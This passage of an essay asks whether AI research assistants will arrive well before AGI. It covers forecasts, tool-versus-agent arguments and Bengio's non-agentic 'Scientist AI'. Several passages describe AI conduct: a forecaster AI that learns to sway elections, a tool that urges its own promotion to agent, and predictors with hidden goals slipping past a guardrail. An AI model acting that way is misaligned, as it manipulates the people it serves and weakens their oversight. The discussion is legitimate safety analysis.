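Besides the missing know-how, the models made plain factual mistakes, which newer ones would probably make less often. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are very old by the standards of December 2026, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could achieve with today's assistants. It is better evidence that high scores on written tests can overstate how much an assistant helps someone who has to do the work by hand.

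Desk work also involves unwritten knowledge, such as which copy of a dataset to trust. Learning it requires being around for months and remembering what happened, but not having a body.

### Learning that lasts

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally don't change the weights after releasing the model, so conversations with users don't affect them. During a task, the model can use anything in the text it is working from, including the user's corrections. It loses this text when the task ends, unless other software saves some of it and supplies it next time.

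In practice, today's assistants therefore do most of their lasting learning by keeping good notes, and the models got better at this during 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra chose which notes to carry forward while playing games whose rules nobody had explained. It recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had invented. The models in the simulated humanoid test likewise kept everything they had learned from practice in their own files. *EmbodiedRSI* improved the software around a robot's model and left the model unchanged.

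Other results are less encouraging. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that suggested AI struggles to learn from experience. Models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, several times, and Epoch AI takes the better score from the last two games, which is fairly generous. ARIA's Albert also gained little from its memory of earlier runs. Both results predate the strongest current models, which might well do better.

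Notes also have limits that a better model won't entirely remove. An assistant that writes 500 words of notes every working day will have about 120,000 words after a year, and it has to find the right paragraph when it needs it. If it draws the wrong lesson from a failed experiment, it may repeat the mistake every time it consults the note. And it can't write down a skill that nobody knows how to put into words. Code partly solves this last problem, because a model that finds a good way to grip a cup can save the program that did it.

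The alternative is to keep training the model's weights on each user's work. This could capture habits and skills that are hard to describe, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. The developer would also have to check a different version of the model for every customer.

A chemist with a single question will hardly notice any of this. Over a two-year project, though, she would want an assistant that improves as a junior colleague does, and today's systems probably still fall well short of that. But if an assistant with good notes could pick up any new desk job as fast as a person, we could fairly say it had learned the job, even though its weights had not changed. Lasting learning could therefore arrive gradually, through better notes and better use of them, and for desk work this may well happen before robots can reliably do laundry.

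### Could someone else supply the hands?

An assistant without a body can still tell a person how to do lab work. If this works well, the lack of a body matters much less for research than you would expect from the state of robotics.

How much human hands add seems to depend on the person's training. Trained researchers ran Robin's experiments and corrected its choice of material, but most of the novices in the 2025 trial got stuck. A trained technician also contributes know-how, and she can notice an odd colour or smell that the assistant would never have asked about.

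Assistants can sometimes make up for a person's lack of expertise. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of researchers with no background in robotics tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long on the tasks it completed. In a follow-up with a newer model, Opus 4.7, a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's actions. Anthropic reports that, of the tasks Opus could attempt, it completed every one that a human team had managed, and did so at least ten times faster. The original experiment involved only eight people, and programming a robot dog is much closer to a language model's strengths than growing cells is. Still, the person's role went from writing the program to approving it within a few model generations.

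Automated laboratories already do some chemistry without human hands, and general-purpose robots might eventually do the same for other experiments. Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on tasks that included transferring liquids with a pipette, according to 凤凰网, although a laboratory would need to know how often it spilled them.

Relying on people also slows the work. A technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an assistant that can plan the next experiment in minutes will spend most of the week waiting for her. This delay matters less when cells need days to grow anyway.

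A research assistant can usually rely on a skilled technician to do its physical work. This doesn't help it meet a definition of AGI that includes physical work, because the system still can't do that work itself. It also doesn't solve the problem of memory. If the assistant has forgotten why last month's experiment failed, the technician has to remember and notice when the assistant is about to suggest the same experiment again.

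## What did forecasters predict?

Few long-running forecasts specifically cover a research assistant, but the forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about general AI, one much easier than the other. In late October 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the easier one and November 2030 for the harder one. The three years between these dates don't necessarily match the time between a capable assistant and AGI, because neither question describes an assistant and both have some odd requirements.

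### What each question requires

The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). To count as "weakly general", an AI system has to do four things that a typical college graduate would find easy:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize in an old chatbot competition
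- resolve Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the classic Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

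According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must have all these skills and be able to explain how it works.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, gives the criteria. Again a single system has to meet all four:

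- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine, and everyone can send text, images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people
- average at least 90 per cent on a question-and-answer test covering many subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each
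- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem

A system needs to pass the Turing test in only one well-designed demonstration and to assemble only one car. A robot that built one car after many failures could therefore qualify, even if it were too unreliable for factory use. The question can also close if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or if a majority of a three-person committee decides that it does.

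The main obstacles left are probably the conversation and the car, since today's models already do well on harder tests than the exam and the programming problems.

### How the dates have moved

Metaculus gives each median with a range that covers the middle half of the forecast. In late October 2026, the range was 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI and 26 March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. Forecasters thus gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would not arrive before October 2036.

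The start of the first range was about a month in the past. Some forecasters may have forgotten to update. Others may think an existing system qualifies. The rules for general AI use the date a system's abilities became public, even if the judgement comes later, and the easier question probably works the same way.

The table shows how the medians have changed. The figures before 2024 are from The Decoder and from Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

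| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | |
| 2022, before October | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | Nearly 15 years |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5 years 9 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
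| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |
| Early December 2026 | | April 2030 | |

If the date for weakly general AI hasn't moved since October, the difference is now about two years and eight months.

Both forecast dates moved much closer in 2022 and early 2023. The date for weakly general AI has since moved back and forth. In early 2025 Metaculus forecast 2026, and by June 2026 it forecast June 2028. The date is now about 20 months later than it was in 2023, even though AI has improved enormously since then. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it moved by only six weeks, while the date for general AI moved more than two and a half years closer. Almost all of the recent narrowing of the gap between the two dates therefore comes from the general AI forecast.

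### What the difference does and doesn't measure

The difference between two medians can differ from the typical wait between two events, as a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* pointed out. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which weakly general AI and then general AI arrive in 2027 and 2040, 2028 and 2029, or 2035 and 2036. The medians are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart, but the wait is only one year in two of the three futures.

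The two questions also attract somewhat different people, and forecasts from separate questions can fit together badly. In late October 2026, forecasters on a third Metaculus question expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can build a model car. A superintelligence without a robot body is conceivable, but the mismatch may simply reflect who answered, since only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

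A larger problem is that the criteria for weakly general AI are out of date. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick said that AI had reportedly met three of the four, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The question requires a single system to meet all four criteria, and these are three different models. But newer models soon replaced each of them, and it would be surprising if the newer ones had lost these abilities.

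*Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020 because it tests whether a system can explore when rewards are rare. By late 2026 the best models could win most of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, so they will probably be able to beat an old Atari game before long. But somebody has to run the test under the right conditions and publish the result, and companies have little reason to do this for a game that doesn't matter to their customers. The SAT rule is a bigger problem because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web and rarely disclose enough for anyone to confirm that it contains fewer than ten SAT exams.

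The Turing test has a different flaw, since a chatbot can fail it by following its developer's rules, however intelligent it is. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only adversarial one. A judge can try anything, including asking for something that a commercial chatbot's developer forbids it to write, and the chatbot then reveals that it is a machine by refusing. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and says that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI.

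Pretending to be human isn't even desirable in a research assistant. A chemist has no use for an assistant that calculates as slowly as she does or hides how quickly it can read papers. Neither question tests whether a system can find the right paper, cite it correctly or admit ignorance, so an excellent assistant could fail both and a poor one might pass the easier one.

Besides robotics, general AI also requires a longer and harder conversation than weakly general AI, wide expertise and good programming. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference of about three years is due to robotics.

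In a 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted when an "advanced AI" without a body would arrive. It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve the APPS problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports that the median date was 2060 among superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and 2046 among experts. The Metaculus forecast for general AI at the time was 2040, under a definition that included a robot. Leaving out the robot should make the date earlier, but both tournament dates were later, so the choice of forecasters evidently mattered more than the robot requirement.

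Another pair of forecasts from the same tournament better shows whether the superforecasters expected a general-purpose assistant before AGI. They gave advanced AI a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2060. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply and fully, or transform the economy to a comparable extent, by 2070. So they seem to have expected a system that could talk, answer questions and write programs long before one that could do everyone's job. But the survey offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar notes that the forecasters' views were inconsistent in other ways.

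### Will an oracle come first?

On Metaculus, Haifisch asks in *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* whether the first superintelligence will be a system that only answers questions. In autumn 2024, the median of 149 forecasts was 77 per cent and the mean was 70 per cent.

This forecast is about systems much more powerful than a research assistant, so it supports an assistant arriving before AGI less strongly than it appears to. An oracle superintelligence would give better answers than any human expert, while a research assistant is useful if it saves a competent scientist an afternoon. Such an assistant could exist for years without resolving the forecasting question, and arguably one has existed since 2024.

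Most of today's assistants aren't strictly oracles. Developers have moved a long way towards agents since that snapshot, which probably makes it less likely that the first superintelligence will only answer questions. If it is an agent, the forecasters will have been wrong about oracles, but that wouldn't be evidence against a research assistant arriving early.

Forecasters who expect a superintelligent oracle first may not expect other superintelligent AI to take much longer. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created*, asked how long the oracle would then take to arrive, and in late October 2025 the median answer was 22.4 months. For a superintelligent AI of any kind, it was 32.8 months. These figures put the oracle about ten months ahead, but the second should not be larger than the first, because "any kind" should include an oracle. Again, different people answered the two questions.

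### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers show a much larger gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50 per cent probability, in this survey and two earlier ones.

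| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates is hard to make sense of. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

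Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but suspect that the wording of the questions was a large part of it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

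Even smaller changes of wording had large effects. Some respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and others gave a probability for each of several years. For the question about every task, the first group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The combined forecast is a fairer summary than either median, but it removes the gap between the task and occupation answers, which might have been evidence about an intermediate stage.

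Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks are more useful here. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares some of them with what happened. Experts expected AI to answer open-ended questions well in 2026 and to write a bestselling novel in 2046. The table gives 2022 as the actual date for answering such questions well. That seems to overrate the chatbots of 2022, but the experts were right that answering questions would come well before some other language tasks.

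### Forecasts from 2026

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), avoids the confusion between tasks and jobs. It reports forecasts from April and May 2026 and defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

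The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast amounts to roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

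These dates are about 20 years later than Metaculus' date for general AI, even though this definition of AGI doesn't include physical tasks. The definition explains part of the difference. A system could pass one conversation test and build one car while still being worse than a good accountant at much of accountancy. It might also take years for most of a panel to agree that AGI had arrived. The survey suggests that even the non-physical part of AGI could be a long way off, in which case a research assistant could arrive well before it.

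The experts' dates are probably too late. The panel also predicted the longest software tasks, measured by the time a person would need, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours by about 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. By November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours, which corresponded to perhaps seven hours at 80 per cent, though METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

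*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a stake in the result, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

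Forecasters who expected AGI soon have a decent short-term record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some evidence for their longer-term views, but not much, because someone who correctly predicts next year's test scores can still misjudge what else an AI needs before it can do a job. OpenAI's agents do much worse on the company's own work than one would expect from METR's figures, and forecasts about every non-physical occupation depend on how quickly that difference disappears.

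It therefore seems reasonable to move the experts' 2050 a good deal closer, but not all the way to 2030 on this evidence alone.

### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI will transform the world quickly, while Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, thinks it might. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), they discuss what would change his mind. His main argument is that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and few customers want a system to make its early mistakes on them. He thinks the claim is testable but too broad for a Metaculus question, so he prefers to look at several indicators and use judgement.

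Narayanan was much less sceptical about research tools. He found deep research systems more useful than agents that shop on the web, because they write reports rather than take actions whose mistakes are harder to put right. For example, a reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a wrong purchase has to be returned. His view fits quite well with a research assistant arriving long before AGI.

He and Cotra discussed several results that would count against him:

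- Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- He would also be impressed by a practical skill that developers had produced mostly in the laboratory, such as driving, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
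- Cotra asked what he would think if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move significant amounts of money. He said that would substantially change his views.

In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asked about a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, and Narayanan agreed that this would significantly change his assessment.

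With less than a month of 2026 left, that probably hasn't happened. Today's assistants are general enough but not reliable enough. Even OpenAI's researchers, who know better than almost anyone what to delegate, have to step in or accept failure on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they give to agents. A couple planning a wedding would want a much higher success rate before trusting an assistant with their credit card.

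The test about AI companies is closer to being met. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work, but under human supervision, which is far from running a team or approving purchases. If that share keeps rising as fast as it did earlier in the year, Narayanan may get his evidence from AI companies before AI can reliably plan a wedding.

AI systems showed a similar weakness in long, open-ended work when Cotra reviewed her 2026 forecasts in August. Her harder game-design test, in *Hurtling through 2026*, was for a model to produce an excellent game from a one-paragraph prompt. One way to pass was to write an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play that she considered as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*. She consulted two AI models, Sol and Fable, and both agreed that no system had managed it yet.

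## Would the assistant remain a stage of its own?

A research assistant could arrive before AGI and still be a brief stage. People might soon turn it into an independent agent, or it might speed up AI research so much that AGI followed within months.

### Why tools might become agents

When Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, he thought most software already worked by making suggestions to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A computer doesn't ask permission before it reallocates its memory, and a factory robot doesn't advise a worker on how to move. People notice the programs that consult them, but for most software, consulting a person isn't worth the trouble.

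The writer Gwern Branwen took this further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for half the time a company's trading system takes to make a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the delay, and the company gains more by removing them.

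Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which players can consult a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were mostly choosing between moves the program suggested. From about 2007, people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square, and today they mainly prepare openings. So the partnership between person and machine was a real stage, but it lasted only about a decade. It could last longer in research, which has no equivalent of playing the game to the end to find out who was right, or it could be shorter because AI is improving much faster now.

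His more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent, because learning involves choices about what to study, how long to think and which experiment to run. Suppose a material's melting point could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A learner given results for random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate it to within about a degree, while one who chooses the temperatures can halve the range each time and needs only ten. Few real problems are this tidy, but the example shows that choosing one's own data can make learning much faster.

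Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, since it can always decline to act. This is true of an ideal agent, but a real one has to learn when acting helps, and today's agents haven't fully learned this. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search more, for example, its sources supported a much smaller share of its claims.

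Yudkowsky also doubted that tools and agents would stay separate, because he thought a tool that could answer very hard questions would need much the same machinery as an agent. It took computer scientists about 30 years to produce a program that could solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. A planning tool that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. If he is right, building an assistant for the hardest questions is not much easier than building an agent.

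He also doubted that people could check such a tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody could tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, however, so the problem is more serious for plans that people can't first try on a small scale.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be made an agent. A good plan makes the best use of all available resources, including the AI itself. If a hospital asked a tool for the fastest way to develop a drug, an honest answer might be to let the tool run the laboratory. The hospital could refuse, but it would be giving up the plan that the tool rated highest.

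### From chatbots to agents

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. In 2024 most people used language models by typing a question and reading the answer. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for about three times as many hours as its staff worked. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the obvious explanation that AI companies build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

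The claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models got most of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text they didn't choose, so a great deal of intelligence was possible without agency. But many of the gains since then have come from the kinds of choices Gwern listed. Models now decide when to search and what code to run, and they can spend longer on harder problems, which raises their test scores substantially.

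These changes have largely replaced the oracle, but they haven't ended the assistant stage. Co-Scientist does a great deal by itself, but a scientist still decides what to test. A system can take hundreds of steps by itself and still be an assistant, as long as a person chooses the goal and can check the result.

The assistant stage would end if people gave up those two jobs, and how much they would gain by doing so depends on the field. A cell biologist who spends a day deciding what to do after a three-week experiment adds less than 5 per cent to the time it took. But if an AI researcher's agent finishes a two-hour experiment and then waits eight hours for her to wake up, it is idle for eight of those ten hours. People will therefore probably be most tempted to give up the two jobs in AI research, where a mistake could affect every later system.

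### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the most developed attempt to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a question-answering part uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose one theory of a disease has a 70 per cent chance of being right and implies that a drug has a 90 per cent chance of working. A rival theory has a 30 per cent chance of being right and implies that the drug has a 20 per cent chance of working. The system would weight each estimate by the probability that its theory is right, and put the drug's chances at 69 per cent.

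Bengio and colleagues see three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists with their research, act as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do, and help people build superintelligent AI more safely. In the first use, it would be a research assistant. It could even design experiments without being an agent, by calculating which test would best distinguish between competing theories and leaving a person to run it.

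A standard language model would be unsuitable for this because it learns from text whose writers were trying to persuade, entertain or mislead. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy planned at LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Before training, software would label most statements with their sources. For example, the false claim that the Sun goes around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy made that claim. A small number of statements, such as verified proofs and the outputs of computer programs, would appear as plain facts. To explain why somebody made a claim, the system would have to estimate whether the claim was true. Users could then ask questions in the form reserved for facts and get the system's estimate of the truth rather than an imitation of what a person might say.

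The other important part of the design is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. For example, if voters trusted an AI enough, it could make either candidate win by predicting that candidate's victory, so an AI rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to influence elections. LawZero would instead ask it how likely a result would be *if* it gave a particular forecast. The system could then estimate its own influence without being rewarded for using it. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

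### How strong is the guarantee?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned these ideas into a mathematical argument. They assume that a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself considers too likely to cause a specified harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would still increase the odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem is

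probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we take all the predictors that a neural network's random starting values could produce and group them by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion instead, the theorem guarantees nothing.

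The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that *C* is finite, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating the danger in its answers to 20 particular questions. If it had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so on each question, the chance of all 20 mistakes would be one in 10<sup>40</sup>. They also expect *C* to be small because training does not use information about the consequences of the predictor's answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

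The first argument is weaker if the mistakes have a common cause. A predictor that was wrong about how a toxin spreads might get all 20 questions wrong, and the chance of that could be close to 1 per cent.

It is also very hard to measure *R* for very accurate networks, where it matters most because a trained predictor is supposed to be very accurate. Such networks are so rare among random ones that nobody could collect a sample and count how many are dangerous. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialised neural network, and answered "Not much". That is true of typical random networks, which can't do anything useful either.

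The theorem covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, several predictors interacting, or agents that use the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for the software that labels the training data, but don't provide a finished version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The theorem is a good reason to build a small Scientist AI and test it, but weak evidence that a large one would be safe.

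### Can a scientist learn without acting?

Some critics think the design would be bad at science. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that if two things tend to occur together, either could cause the other, or something else could cause both. Scientists often run an experiment to find out which is true. The critic concludes that a system that can't experiment will always be behind those that can.

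That goes too far, because other people's experiments are in the training data. A model can read about a clinical trial and learn that a drug caused patients to recover, even though the model didn't treat them. A harder point to answer is that a learner who can choose experiments may need far fewer of them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can estimate how much information each possible experiment would provide. If a person then ran the most informative one, the predictor would get much of the benefit of choosing. Having a person run the experiments would add little time in biology but a lot in AI research.

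Money and time may be bigger obstacles. To get the full guarantee, developers would have to train a Scientist AI from scratch, and Bengio estimated that a full-scale version would cost billions. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper, but the guarantee wouldn't apply. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, notes that critics think Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

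Bengio hopes to persuade companies by showing that the design is more capable as well as safer, since the system has to break its reasoning into claims that it can evaluate separately. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably be investing more in the idea if that were true. Bengio replied that they were too focused on competing with each other to consider a different approach, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. Both explanations are plausible, but we would learn more from an experiment comparing two small models trained on the same data, which LawZero plans to run.

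### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio doesn't expect people to stop at a predictor. He told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to design one. A program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then take the action with the highest probability. Wiblin recalled that people used to criticize the plan because turning the predictor into an agent seemed too easy.

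The conversion creates a new risk. Suppose the predictor recognises 9,999 out of 10,000 harmful actions. If somebody asks it about one harmful action, it will almost certainly flag it. But a program that searches through a million harmful actions will find about 100 that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, and if those are also very effective, the program may well choose one. Bengio proposes training the part that chooses actions together with the part that predicts harm, and keeping the search away from cases where the harm estimate is uncertain. He believes the same kind of mathematics can guarantee the safety of such an agent, but the July 2026 paper doesn't attempt to show this.

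So even the leading advocate of non-agentic AI expects people to want agents, and disagrees with the AI companies mainly about how to build them. An assistant that never acts could still be valuable as a guardrail, or in fields where people have time to think, but it probably won't be the main kind of AI for long.

### When assistants speed up AI research

The assistant stage could also be short because assistants help build their successors. They write code and run experiments, which helps researchers produce a better model sooner, and that model is then a better assistant. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this is already happening, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

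Whether this feedback loop keeps accelerating progress depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement requires 1.2 times as much work as the previous one, it will take 80 per cent as long. Ten improvements would then take about four and a half years, compared with 26 years if research never got faster. But if each improvement requires twice as much work as the previous one, it will take a third longer, and ten will take about 50 years.

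Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Time horizons are now doubling about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and 2025, as one would expect if the feedback were strong. But companies have also greatly increased their spending on chips and staff, so the assistants may have caused only part of the speedup.

Computing power limits the loop even if ideas remain easy to find. Training a large model can take months, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to explain why companies would remove people from the loop, also shows how much the remaining slow steps matter. The table shows how long it would take to do AI research that now takes ten years.

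| Share of research time that assistants can speed up | If they make that part ten times as fast | If they make that part instant |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 6 months |

If half of research time goes to waiting for experiments, even a perfect assistant can at most double the speed of research. But an assistant can reduce that share by choosing experiments well, which makes some unnecessary, and by writing more efficient code, which allows more experiments on the same chips. Small experiments are quick, but ideas that work in a small model sometimes fail in a large one.

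The need for human judgement is another limit. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and complain about the agents' judgement, so people have to read proposals and decide which results to believe. If agents produce ten times as many results, reviewers will either fall behind or check less carefully. A company could remove this limit by letting AI choose the research questions and judge the answers. In AI research, that would end the assistant stage, because the system would then be an independent researcher. OpenAI's target dates for its research intern and its automated researcher are only 18 months apart. Companies often miss such targets, and people would still supervise the automated researcher, but OpenAI clearly doesn't plan for a long interval.

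The feedback loop probably shortens the wait more for an AGI that only has to think than for one that also has to do physical work. Faster AI research can produce better software for robots, but somebody still has to build the robots and test them on physical tasks such as laundry. Forecasts of AGI may already allow for the loop, so it would be a mistake to halve Metaculus' difference of about three years between weakly general and general AI on the grounds that assistants will double the speed of research.

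### Why the length of the interval matters for safety

Some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on this interval. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, published *A minimal viable product for alignment* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version that is good enough to use. Leike suggested that people could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help find better alignment methods, use those methods on a more capable system, and repeat the process, without having to solve alignment once and for all.

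OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, but the idea remains influential.

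A long interval doesn't help much by itself if assistants speed up other AI research as much as safety research. Suppose that AGI is *N* years away without assistants. If assistants make research on AI capabilities *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, the interval shrinks to *N*/*c* years. The amount of safety research that people can do before AGI, measured in years of work at the old pace, is

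*N* × *s*/*c*

If *N* is six and assistants triple the speed of both safety research and other AI research, AGI arrives in two years and safety researchers do six years' worth of work, the same amount as without assistants. If safety research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, they do three years' worth, and if it becomes six times as fast, they do 12. The plan therefore depends on assistants speeding up safety research more than other AI research, or on people deliberately slowing other AI research down.

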